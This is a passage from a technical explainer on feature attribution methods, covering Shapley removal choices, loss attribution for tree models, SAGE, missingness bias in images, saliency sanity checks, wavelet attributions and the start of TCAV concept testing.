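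The same thing happens to a lesser degree with ordinary correlations. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation $\rho$, and that the model's output is $b$. For the row $(1, 1)$, conditional removal gives $a$ a score of $\rho/2$ and $b$ a score of $1 - \rho/2$. If the correlation is 0.8, $a$ gets 40% of the credit even though the model never uses it.

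### Which kind of removal should you use?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that both kinds have serious problems.

Conditional removal needs a model of how all the columns depend on each other, in addition to the model being explained, because the raw data are rarely enough. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if every value in a row is unique in its column, any one of them identifies the row, so all columns get the same score. One can treat similar values as equal, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

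Adding a redundant column also changes conditional scores, as Kumar and colleagues show in general. For example, suppose the output is $ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent with mean 0 and both equal 1 in the row to explain. The output is 1 if both are known and averages 0 otherwise, so each gets a score of 1/2. If we add a column $c$ that copies $b$, knowing $a$ and either copy determines the output, so $a$ gets 2/3 while $b$ and $c$ get 1/6 each. The score of $a$ is now four times that of $b$, although the predictions have not changed.

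Independent removal avoids these problems but creates rows that could not exist. Kumar and colleagues consider a table whose third column is the product of the first two. Replacing the third column independently breaks this relationship, and nothing in training makes the model behave sensibly on the resulting rows. Kumar and colleagues describe earlier researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated illegally on real rows but behaved differently on the artificial rows used by a popular Shapley method, so that the explanations looked fair.

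Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each kind of removal answers a legitimate question. Independent removal shows which columns the model uses, while conditional removal shows which columns carry information about its output. They tested this on two tasks.

The first was to help loan applicants lower their predicted risk of default. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's columns by Shapley value, then set the top ones to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the independent ranking. This was close to guaranteed, because for a linear model the independent score of column $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is its coefficient and $\mu_i$ its mean. That is exactly how much the output falls when the column is set to its average. The test is still relevant to applicants, who want to know how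 much changing a column would lower their predicted risk.

The second task was to find the genes behind a simulated drug response. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and made the response depend on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one column from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes that the lasso had left out. Switching to a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes also helped, without conditional removal.

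For debugging, independent removal is usually the better default because the engineer wants to know what the model does. Conditional removal can help find proxies. If a bank removes ethnicity from its table but the model relies on a postcode that predicts it, ethnicity can still get a conditional score. But the score does not show that the model was given ethnicity. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis can find proxies. When columns are linked by definition, as in the product example, it makes sense to treat them as one unit and replace them together.

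*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as ongoing, and *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to unify the two versions of the Shapley value by splitting it into parts.

In practice, the type of removal often depends on the software. Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP, a widely used program, defines its scores with conditional removal but computes them with independent removal. The default method for trees falls between the two. At a split on a missing column, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training rows went each way. This takes some correlations into account, but a column that no tree splits on always gets zero. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone reporting attributions state how they defined a missing feature.

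### Attributing the loss of a tree model

Many models for tables are sums of decision trees. Each tree asks a series of questions about the columns, such as whether the patient is over 60, and ends at a leaf containing a number. The prediction is the sum of these numbers over all the trees. Lundberg and colleagues' method, TreeExplainer, uses this structure to compute Shapley values without going through all $2^d$ sets of columns. To attribute the loss on one row, it works as follows:

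1. Choose a background row, which supplies the values of missing columns.
2. Start at the top of a tree. If both rows give the same answer to a question, follow that branch. If they differ, follow both branches and record which row's value leads down each.
3. Each leaf reached in this way corresponds to a mixture of the two rows. Suppose that $V$ columns separated the rows on the way to a leaf with the number $w$, and that $U$ of them took their values from the row being explained. Each of those $U$ columns gets $w\,\frac{(U-1)!\,(V-U)!}{V!}$, and each of the other $V - U$ gets $-w\,\frac{U!\,(V-U-1)!}{V!}$.
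4. Add up these amounts over all leaves and trees. The totals are the exact Shapley values of the output, with the background row as the baseline.
5. Convert them to loss scores by multiplying by the change in loss between the two rows divided by the change in output.
6. Repeat with other background rows and average the results. Lundberg and colleagues used 200.

Step 5 is an approximation taken from Lundberg and Lee's earlier work. For squared loss, the ratio is the multiplier from the previous section (the sum of the errors at the two rows), so the loss scores are exact if the columns do not interact. If they do interact, the scores can be wrong. For the earlier example, $f = 2a + 2ab$, the approximation gives loss scores of 3 and 1 instead of the correct 1 and 3. Averaging over many background rows does not remove this error.

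To see what the loss scores add, suppose a hospital uses a model to predict how long an operation will take, in hours. The model sums the outputs of two trees. The first gives 2 if the patient has general anaesthesia and 1 otherwise. The second gives 2 if the operation is in room 6, where surgeons do the longest procedures, and 0 otherwise. The model predicts 4 hours for an operation in room 6 under general anaesthesia, and 1 hour for the background row, which has neither feature.

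Then somebody accidentally swaps the labels of room 6 and another room. The table now lists "room 6" for an operation that took place in the other room and lasted only 2 hours.

| | True duration | Output scores (anaesthesia, room 6) | Multiplier | Loss scores (anaesthesia, room 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 4 | 1, 2 | −3 | −3, −6 |
| Swapped label | 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 2 |

The output scores stay the same because the model still treats "room 6" the same way. The loss score for room 6 changes from −6 to 2, so the column now harms the prediction instead of helping it. Some of the loss is also attributed to the anaesthesia column, although nothing is wrong with it, so a single row is weak evidence. Over many operations, the anaesthesia column would still lower the loss in all the other rooms, while the room 6 column would not.

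### The hospital study

Lundberg and colleagues tried this on a table with 2,185 columns describing 147,000 real procedures from two large hospitals. They trained a model of procedure duration on the first year of data and used the next three years to simulate its deployment. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13.

The swap was not visible in the total loss, because only a small share of procedures took place in those rooms. But the average loss score of the room 6 column changed clearly from negative to positive when the swap began. Monitoring the inputs alone might also have missed the swap, because exchanging the names of two equally busy rooms does not change how often each name appears.

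The loss scores also led to two problems that the researchers had not planted:

- **General anaesthesia.** The loss score of this column spiked shortly after the simulated deployment began. At one hospital, a link between two parts of the records system had broken, so the field for the type of anaesthesia stayed blank when it should have said "general anaesthesia".
- **Atrial fibrillation.** One column marked a procedure that treats an irregular heartbeat by destroying small areas of heart tissue. At first the column lowered the loss, but it gradually became less useful and ended up raising it. The hospital had started using faster equipment and specialised staff, so the procedure no longer took as long as the model expected.

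These unplanned finds are better evidence than the swapped rooms, where the researchers already knew which column to look at. They also show why someone has to investigate after an alarm. Both problems appeared only as a column that had begun to raise the loss, but the anaesthesia problem called for a repair to the records system, while the heart procedure called for retraining on recent data. Some of the 2,185 columns would also show large changes by chance, so an engineer would need a rule for choosing which to investigate.

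Loss monitoring requires the true outcomes. A hospital knows how long an operation took as soon as it ends, but another of Lundberg and colleagues' models predicts kidney failure within four years. Its owners might have to wait that long to learn that a column had gone wrong.

The method also replaces columns independently, so if a table has a separate yes-or-no column for each operating room, the artificial rows can place one operation in two rooms or in none. Treating the room columns as one unit would avoid this, but it would also hide which room had the problem.

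### SAGE: dividing up a model's overall performance

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced a method for attributing a model's performance over a whole dataset. SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, starts from the loss of a model that gives everyone the average prediction. It then measures how much the loss falls when the model can use a set of columns $S$:

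$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $Y$ is the true outcome, $f_\varnothing$ is the average prediction and $f_S(X_S)$ is the model's average output when it knows only the columns in $S$. The SAGE values are the Shapley values of $v_f$. They add up to the total improvement over the average prediction, and a positive value means that the column helps. (The sign is the opposite of a loss score, where a negative value means that the column helps.)

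SAGE values equal the average of the Shapley values for the loss on each row, with the sign reversed. SAGE estimates this average directly, which in Covert and colleagues' tests took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model runs than explaining every row precisely. It works with any model. Its definition uses conditional removal, but the algorithm uses independent removal because it is much easier to compute. As a result, the values reflect what the model uses more than what information each column contains.

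Shapley values have the clearest advantage over simpler methods when columns are redundant. One common simpler method is to drop a column, retrain the model and see how much worse it gets. If two columns are identical, dropping either one makes no difference, so both look useless. Shapley values also consider sets that contain neither column, so both get credit.

Covert and colleagues tested several methods by training thousands of new models on different subsets of columns. For each method, they measured how well the total score of the included columns predicted each new model's performance. The table shows the correlations for three of the datasets.

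| Method | Bank marketing | Bike rentals | Credit quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 |
| Shuffle one column | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.957 |
| Train on one column alone | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.954 |
| Drop one column and retrain | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.262 |

SAGE did well, but shuffling the values in one column and measuring the rise in loss did almost as well on all three. An engineer who wants a quick ranking could reasonably start with shuffling and save SAGE for tables with many interactions or near-duplicate columns.

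SAGE can also detect corrupted columns. Covert and colleagues tested this on the bank dataset, where the task is to predict whether a customer will accept an offer. They increased the month by one in one copy of the test data, and in other copies converted the length of phone calls from minutes to seconds or hours. Each change made the model less accurate, and comparing the SAGE values with those from clean data revealed which column was responsible.

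For data that arrive continuously, a single SAGE calculation soon goes out of date. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iSAGE*, update the values after every new row:

$$\hat\phi_t(i) = (1 - \alpha)\,\hat\phi_{t-1}(i) + \alpha\,\Delta_t(i)$$

For each new row, the algorithm adds the columns in a random order, and $\Delta_t(i)$ is the fall in loss when it adds column $i$. A larger $\alpha$ makes old rows lose influence faster, so the scores react sooner to changes but are noisier. iSAGE fills in missing values from a small store of mostly recent rows. A conditional version trains a separate decision tree to predict each column from the others, then draws replacements from rows in the same leaf.

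### Training rows and held-out rows

Loss attribution can give opposite results on training rows and held-out rows. A column the model has used to memorise the answers looks very useful on the training rows because it lowers the loss there.

Suppose that a disease outcome is 1 or −1, equally often, and that a blood test gives the correct value for 80% of patients. The table also includes a patient number, which has nothing to do with the disease. The model has memorised the outcome for each patient number in the training data, but for a new number it produces 1 or −1 at random. Its prediction is 0.3 times the blood test plus 0.7 times this memorised value. The average prediction is 0, with a squared loss of 1. The SAGE values are then:

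| | Blood test | Patient number | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rows | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Held-out rows | 0.27 | −0.49 | −0.22 |

On the training rows, the patient number seems more than five times as important as the blood test. On new patients, it makes the model worse than giving everyone the average prediction. The blood test looks less important on the training rows because the memorised answers leave it little to add. Attributing the output would not reveal the problem on either set of rows, because the patient number strongly affects the prediction in both.

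The scores are therefore worth computing on both sets. The held-out scores show which columns help on new data, and a large gap between the two suggests memorisation. A negative held-out value is an especially useful warning that the model may not be making the best possible predictions. Covert and colleagues prove that a model that does so has no negative SAGE values under conditional removal and either squared or cross-entropy loss. Small negative values can also come from sampling error or independent removal.

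The held-out rows must come from patients who are not in the training set. The kidney dataset contains 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients, so a random split by visit would put many patients in both sets. A memorised patient number would then look useful on the held-out rows too. Splitting by patient avoids this, but as with the hospital tags, a spurious correlation that also holds for the new patients will still lower the held-out loss.

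The difference also matters for monitoring. In the hospital study, the model's error rose as soon as the simulated deployment began, simply because models usually do better on their training data. Held-out rows from about the same time as the training data would give a fairer baseline for detecting later changes.

### Explaining a single anomalous row

Sometimes only one row needs explaining, such as a day when a building used far more electricity than the model predicted. Common methods applied to the error ignore the observed value, as the previous section explained. Idé and Abe's alternative, likelihood compensation, asks what small change to the columns would make the observed value look normal. For a row $x$ with the observed value $y$, it finds the change $\delta$ that minimises

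$$\frac{\big(y - f(x + \delta)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \nu\lVert\delta\rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the prediction for the changed row is close to $y$. Dividing it by the variance $\sigma^2$ of the model's usual errors makes a given error count for less where the model is normally inaccurate. The other terms keep the change small and set many of its entries to exactly zero. Each nonzero entry is the score for its column.

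The earlier model $f = 3a + b$ predicts 4 at the row $(1, 1)$. With very small penalties and only the $\lambda$ term in use, the scores for $a$ and $b$ are about −0.3 and −0.1 if the observed value is 3, and about 0.3 and 0.1 if it is 5. Shapley values of the output, with zeros as the baseline, are 3 and 1 in both cases.

These scores are suggested corrections to the columns. They do not divide up the error, so likelihood compensation is not an attribution in the strict sense, but corrections can be easier to act on. In a dataset of Californian house prices, the most anomalous district had unusually large households and unusually low incomes. Household size got a score close to zero because it had little to do with prices. Income got a large positive score, meaning that incomes were surprisingly low for such expensive houses.

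The method only needs to run the model, without the training data or a baseline. Idé and Abe used it on an office building in India, where a commercial tool predicted electricity use from 12 columns describing the weather and the time. One month of hourly data contained two anomalous periods, on 2 October and 18–20 October. They computed one set of corrections for each day. Around 19 October, the largest corrections were for the time of day and the columns marking Saturday and Sunday, which suggested that a weekday had looked like a weekend.

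The 19th and 2 October both turned out to be national holidays. The building was probably working normally, but the model had no column for holidays. LIME showed much the same weekly pattern throughout the month, and a check for unusual column values mostly picked up changes in the weather.

No method could have scored the missing holiday column. Likelihood compensation highlighted the closest available columns, and a person who knew the calendar had to connect them to the holiday. The method alone also cannot show whether the fault lies in the model or the building, since either could produce the same gap between prediction and observation.

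The main benefit of likelihood compensation may be that it shows the direction of the correction. Idé and Abe compared methods on five outliers from each of three public datasets. On average, LIME agreed with likelihood compensation on 80% to 100% of the top quarter of columns, depending on the dataset, and Shapley values agreed on 67% to 80%. The signs agreed less often, matching for only 48% to 85% of columns with LIME. An engineer who only wants to know which columns to inspect may do fine with a standard method, but to learn whether a value was too high or too low for the observed outcome, she needs a method that takes the outcome into account.

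## Why are pixels a harder case than columns or words?

Unlike table columns, pixels have no fixed meaning and no natural replacement values. They also largely repeat the information in their neighbours. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not which property of that part.

### A pixel has no fixed meaning

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, note that a word typically carries some meaning by itself, whereas a pixel matters mainly through its relation to other pixels. A single grey pixel in an X-ray could belong to a rib, a metal token or the background. Its position doesn't tell us which, because the pixel in row 40, column 180 may show a hospital tag in one image and a shoulder in the next, and moving the camera slightly changes what every pixel shows.

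This rules out much of what engineers can do with columns. A SAGE value for one pixel would average the effect of tags in some images with the effect of shoulders in others. Such averages make sense only when the images line up, for example if a hospital always puts its tag in the same corner.

### Neighbouring pixels are redundant

Suppose a tag covers 400 pixels, all bright, and the model outputs 1 if at least one of them is bright and 0 otherwise. Removing any single pixel changes nothing, so a method that removes pixels one at a time gives each a score of 0. Shapley values give each pixel 1/400, because only the first tag pixel added raises the output, and each is equally likely to come first. Removing the whole tag lowers the output from 1 to 0. Correlated columns cause the same problem, but few tables contain 400 near-copies of one column.

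Many of an image's pixels can be redundant. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) trained models on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and hid pixels by setting them to the dataset's average value. With 70% of the pixels hidden at random, a model that only had to tell 0 from 1 was still right 99.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 42.7% when the task was to tell all ten digits apart, which needs more detail.

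The researchers then chose which pixels to hide using the gradient of the loss. They ranked a pixel low if brightening it would raise the loss, and hid the lowest-ranked pixels first. They also tried ranking by the gradient times the pixel's value. The table shows the accuracy on ten digits.

| Pixels hidden | Chosen at random | Lowest by gradient | Lowest by gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
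| 10% | 98.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 73.0% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| 70% | 42.7% | 96.5% | 99.3% |

The model did slightly better with 70% of the image hidden than with all of it visible. Subramanian and colleagues called this anomalous, but a linear approximation explains much of it. Replacing the value $x_i$ with $r$ changes the loss by about

$$(r - x_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

For a low-ranked pixel the gradient is positive, so replacing it with a darker value lowers the loss and a brighter one raises it. This fits another of the paper's results, that the pattern reversed when the hidden pixels were filled with the brightest value in the image. Developers often scale images so that the average value is zero, which makes gradient × input exactly the predicted fall in the loss. That would explain why it did best.

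The loss depends on the correct answer, so the ranking used each image's label to choose which pixels to hide, and hiding them pushed the prediction towards the right class. The gain in accuracy therefore does not show that the hidden pixels mislead the model in ordinary use, and nobody could get the same gain on images without labels.

Another difficulty is choosing a value to replace hidden pixels. In the same study, the researchers hid all but the two highest-ranked pixels from the model that tells 0 from 1. Its accuracy was 99.5% when they filled the rest with the average value and 78.7% when they used the darkest value. Both tests used the same ranking, so the filler accounts for the difference.

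### No colour means "absent"

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, recommends a black image as the baseline for object recognition because it contains no objects. But a pixel that is already black matches this baseline, so it gets a score of exactly zero. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the example of a black camera, whose black pixels very probably help the model to recognise it. The problem is more serious in photographs of skin, because dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for this reason.

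For example, a model's melanoma score might be $10(1 - x)$, where $x$ is the brightness of one lesion pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. If the brightness is 0.05, the score is 9.5.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 10 | −0.5 |
| Grey (0.5) | 5 | 4.5 |
| White (1) | 0 | 9.5 |

With a black baseline, the dark pixel appears to be weak evidence against melanoma. A white baseline corrects this pixel's score but gives no credit to white pixels. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that any constant-colour baseline gives no credit to pixels of its own colour. It proposes expected gradients, which averages the scores over many baselines taken from a dataset, so no colour automatically gets zero.

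Averaging also changes the comparison, because the scores now explain how this image differs from typical images, which may have a different camera angle, lighting or anatomy. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues that each medical image needs its own baseline, a generated counterfactual that shows roughly what the same image would look like if it were normal. In its tests, these baselines consistently gave better attributions than baselines built from normal images of other patients, such as their mean. This approach requires a second model to generate the counterfactuals, and that model's mistakes will affect the scores. Every choice of baseline involves assumptions, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) discusses those behind several common ones.

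### Missingness bias

Methods such as LIME and Shapley values blank out parts of the image and run the model again. The model was not trained on images with blank squares, so its output may change because of the squares themselves. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, named this effect missingness bias and measured it on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes.

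Jain and colleagues compared two kinds of image classifier. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and therefore needs a complete rectangle of pixels. To remove a region, they had to paint it black. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, turns each into a token that records its position, and processes the tokens as a set. They could remove a region from its input by leaving out the corresponding tokens.

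When patches were removed from a picture of a flatworm, the ResNet classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. The transformer predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug". Across the dataset, blacking out a random half of each image concentrated the ResNet's predictions in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new predictions were already largely unrelated to its original ones.

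Other fillers did not solve the problem. Random colours and the dataset's average colour gave similar results. Blurring the region reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise fully blurred images, so blurring doesn't remove all the information.

Jain and colleagues then tested what this does to explanations:

- They ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different filler colours. The most important patches under one colour agreed with those under another hardly more often than random choices would.
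- They removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. For the ResNet, random rankings did about as well as LIME's. For the transformer, LIME's ranking was clearly better than a random ranking or one made for the ResNet.

An engineer who blacks out a suspected hospital tag and sees the diagnosis change therefore can't be sure that the tag caused the change. She should at least black out other regions of the same size for comparison. Jain and colleagues largely removed the bias by retraining the ResNet on images with half of the patches missing, but the explanations then describe the retrained model, which may not have the fault she is looking for.

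Later work found the bias well beyond convolutional networks. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a vision transformer that correctly detects a brain tumour but answers "healthy" when irrelevant patches are black, although the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete inputs, $p_c$, and on inputs with parts removed, $q_c$:

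$$\sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a model calls half of the complete scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37. The bias is zero if the two rates match, but the predictions could still be wrong, because errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

Their remedy leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction to its logits, fitted so that the output for a masked image matches the model's prediction for the complete one. This takes much less computation than retraining and often removed more of the bias, though retraining did better on the brain scans. In their tests, the correction also made the rankings from LIME and Shapley values more accurate. However, random masks sometimes cover the tumour itself, and the correction still learns to predict "tumour", so it could understate the importance of regions that matter.

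### A heatmap shows where, not what

A heatmap that highlights an elephant's ear would look much the same whether the model relied on the ear's outline, its grey colour or its wrinkled skin. In one experiment, saliency maps missed a planted background blur. This matters for debugging because a model can use the wrong property even when the heatmap highlights the right region.

People also tend to trust a heatmap that traces a recognisable object, but such a heatmap may reflect the image more than the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, starting nearest the output. They also trained models to memorise shuffled training labels on small image datasets. A method that explains what a model has learned should give a very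 different map after either change.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, barely changed even when all the weights were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds sharp transitions in a picture without using any model.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many stages of randomising the model's weights. The sizes of the scores stayed correlated with the originals, but their signs did not, so the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost at once. The outline survived because the baseline was all zeros, which makes each score the pixel's value times an average gradient. Randomising the weights changes the gradient but not the pixel values, so the image still affects the map.

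These tests were influential, but later studies weakened the conclusions people drew from them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that the rank correlation for integrated gradients drops close to zero once the last layer is random. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation now passed because its maps highlighted whichever object determined the label. Plain gradients passed too, so whether a method fails can depend on the task.

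Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identified two further problems. The first is that noise passes the test. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated maps have a covariance of about zero, so random speckle gets an almost perfect result while explaining nothing. The other problem is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, no change further up can make the lake matter, and a faithful map should continue to ignore it.

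Binder and colleagues also covered regions with a blurred copy of the image and measured the effect on the prediction. Guided Backpropagation identified influential regions much better than plain or integrated gradients did, whereas the sanity checks had ranked it below them. Researchers still use the checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies them to a transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch. A map that stays the same after every layer is randomised is suspect, but passing the test is only weak evidence that a map is right.

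### Larger units: segments and patches

The simplest way to handle redundancy is to score groups of pixels. Segments, also called superpixels, are groups of adjacent pixels with similar colours. Their borders tend to follow the edges of objects, so a segment is more likely than a single pixel to show something a person could name. Patches are squares on a fixed grid. They can cut an object in half or combine a hospital tag with part of a shoulder, but in a vision transformer they match the tokens, so they are easy to remove.

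Larger units also save computation. A typical 224 × 224 input image has 50,176 pixels but only 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Grouping pixels does not remove missingness bias, though. Jain and colleagues found it in the ResNet with both segments and patches, but very large patches reduced it. A segment's score also does not show whether its colour, shape or texture mattered.

### Changing the representation: wavelets

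Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, rewrite the image in terms of its structure before they attribute anything. Their units are wavelet coefficients, each of which describes how much detail of a certain size there is at a certain place. The simplest version works on two neighbouring pixels $a$ and $b$ and replaces them with their average and half their difference:

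$$s = \frac{a + b}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{a - b}{2}$$

No information is lost, since $a = s + d$ and $b = s - d$. Let $a = 6$ and $b = 2$, so that $s = 4$ and $d = 2$. Now compare a model that responds to brightness, $a + b$, with one that responds to contrast, $a - b$. With zeros as the baseline, integrated gradients give:

| Output | Pixel scores $(a, b)$ | Wavelet scores $(s, d)$ |
|---|---|---|
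| $a + b = 8$ | 6, 2 | 8, 0 |
| $a - b = 4$ | 6, −2 | 0, 4 |

Many heatmaps show only the size of each score, so they would look identical for the two models, but the wavelet scores separate the models completely.

For a whole image, the method has four steps:

1. Compute the averages and differences over the image. The differences describe the finest details, with separate coefficients for horizontal, vertical and diagonal ones.
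2. Repeat the process on the averages to get coarser and coarser scales.
3. Rebuild the image $x$ from the coefficients $z$ and run the model on it. The gradient with respect to the coefficients follows from the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial z}$$

4. Average these gradients, either over noisy copies of the image or along a path from a baseline, as integrated gradients do.

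In a picture of an elephant, the scores concentrated on the trunk and ears, where all scales contributed, from fine skin texture to medium-sized contours and coarse edges. The background needed no fine detail.

Unlike a pixel, a scale means roughly the same thing in every image, so one can add up its scores over a dataset. Kasmi and colleagues did this for 1,000 ImageNet images and found that an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than did ResNets trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs. Earlier researchers had reached the same conclusion by filtering images and rerunning the models many times.

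For a numerical comparison, they added features to a blank input in order of their scores (insertion, where a higher probability is better) and removed them from the full input (deletion, where lower is better).

| Method | Images: insertion, deletion | Sounds: insertion, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on the usual inputs | 0.113, 0.113 | 0.267, 0.047 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.364, 0.303 | 0.274, 0.201 |
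| Integrated gradients on wavelets | 0.447, 0.049 | 0.436, 0.260 |

Wavelets did best on both the insertion and deletion tests for images, but for sounds they did best on insertion and worst on deletion. The image model was a convolutional network, and both tests feed it partly blank inputs, so missingness bias may affect these numbers too.

Attribution with wavelets still needs a baseline. Setting every coefficient to zero produces a blank image, so a uniform area of that colour still gets no credit. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023) describes an earlier method that masks groups of coefficients and measures how much the output varies. This method needs no gradients, but it must run the model on many altered copies of each image.

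### Text: meaning that depends on context

Words are easier to interpret than pixels. "Pneumonia" means nearly the same thing wherever it appears in a report, so an engineer can collect its attribution scores from many documents. She can also delete the word, because language models accept texts of different lengths.

But the effect of a word often depends on the words around it. Suppose a model assigns a sentiment of −2 to "bad", 1 to "not bad", and 0 to both "not" and an empty text. Adding "not" to the empty text changes the output by 0, and adding it to "bad" changes the output by 3, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. The Shapley value of "bad" is −0.5. Both scores are correct, but neither shows that the phrase is mildly positive. Scoring "not bad" as one unit gives 1.

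Deleting words also leaves odd sentences. Sridhar and colleagues found missingness bias in a language model that answered medical questions with some words replaced by a placeholder. They also found it in models of tables. On two datasets, using a tree program's built-in support for missing values may have made it worse. So the bias is not unique to images, although text and tables have more natural replacements. For text, Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase as one possible baseline.

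### Time series: moments or frequencies

A moment in a recording is like a pixel. The value 2.3 seconds after the start may belong to a word in one recording and to silence in another. Moments have a stable meaning only if the recordings line up, for example when each one starts at a heartbeat.

Often the useful unit is a frequency. Suppose a model detects a faulty motor by measuring the strength $A$ of a steady hum in 1,000 samples $x_t = A\cos(\omega t)$, where $\omega$ is the hum's frequency. Its output is

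$$f = \frac{2}{1000}\sum_t x_t\cos(\omega t) = A$$

if the recording contains a whole number of cycles. With silence as the baseline, each sample gets $\frac{2A}{1000}\cos^2(\omega t)$, which is never more than 0.2% of the output. The scores spread thinly over the whole recording and suggest that nothing in particular mattered. If the units are frequencies, the hum gets all the credit.

For a brief sound such as a bird call, both time and frequency matter. Wavelets record both, as does a spectrogram, a grid that shows the loudness of each frequency at each moment. Kasmi and colleagues mixed a recording of a crow with equally strong white noise, which left the model's prediction unchanged. They then rebuilt the sound from the highest-scoring wavelet coefficients, which kept the important parts of the call and removed much of the noise. This is a single example, and they acknowledge that the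 method is not suited to producing explanations people can listen to.

### What each type of data permits

| Data | Units with a stable meaning | How to remove one | What the scores are good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Columns | Use values from other rows | Comparing rows, averaging over the dataset, monitoring the loss |
| Text | Words and phrases, allowing for context | Delete, mask or paraphrase | Finding the influential passage, comparing a word's effect across documents |
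| Time series | Frequencies, or moments in aligned recordings | Filter out a frequency or silence an interval | Identifying a rhythm or locating an event |
| Images | Scales, or positions in aligned images | Drop tokens or fill in realistic content | Locating a region in one image, comparing fine and coarse detail across many |

For an image classifier, an engineer should use patches or segments to find out where to look, and wavelets if she suspects the model relies on texture or sharpness. No patch, segment or wavelet represents a hospital tag everywhere one appears, so a question about tags in general requires a concept.

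## When should an explanation use concepts instead of inputs?

An explanation should use concepts when the suspected property has no fixed place in the input, or when the question is about many inputs at once. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the example of asking whether the concept "woman" affects a model's score for "doctor". The concept can be spread over the whole image, so no single patch of pixels represents it. Blur and lighting in images raise the same problem, as does a hostile tone in text.

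An engineer can name a concept in advance and find its direction from examples, or extract directions from the model's activations and name them afterwards. Both approaches take more work than a heatmap, and they introduce another possible error because a direction may not represent what its name suggests.

### Testing a named concept

The best-known method for named concepts is TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether a knee classifier relies on hospital tags, an engineer would do the following:

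1. Collect images that contain a tag, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the activations $h$ at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the tagged images, is the concept activation vector $v$.
4. For each arthritis image $x$, compute how fast the arthritis logit rises as the activations move along $v$:

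$$S(x) = \nabla_h z_c(x)\cdot v$$

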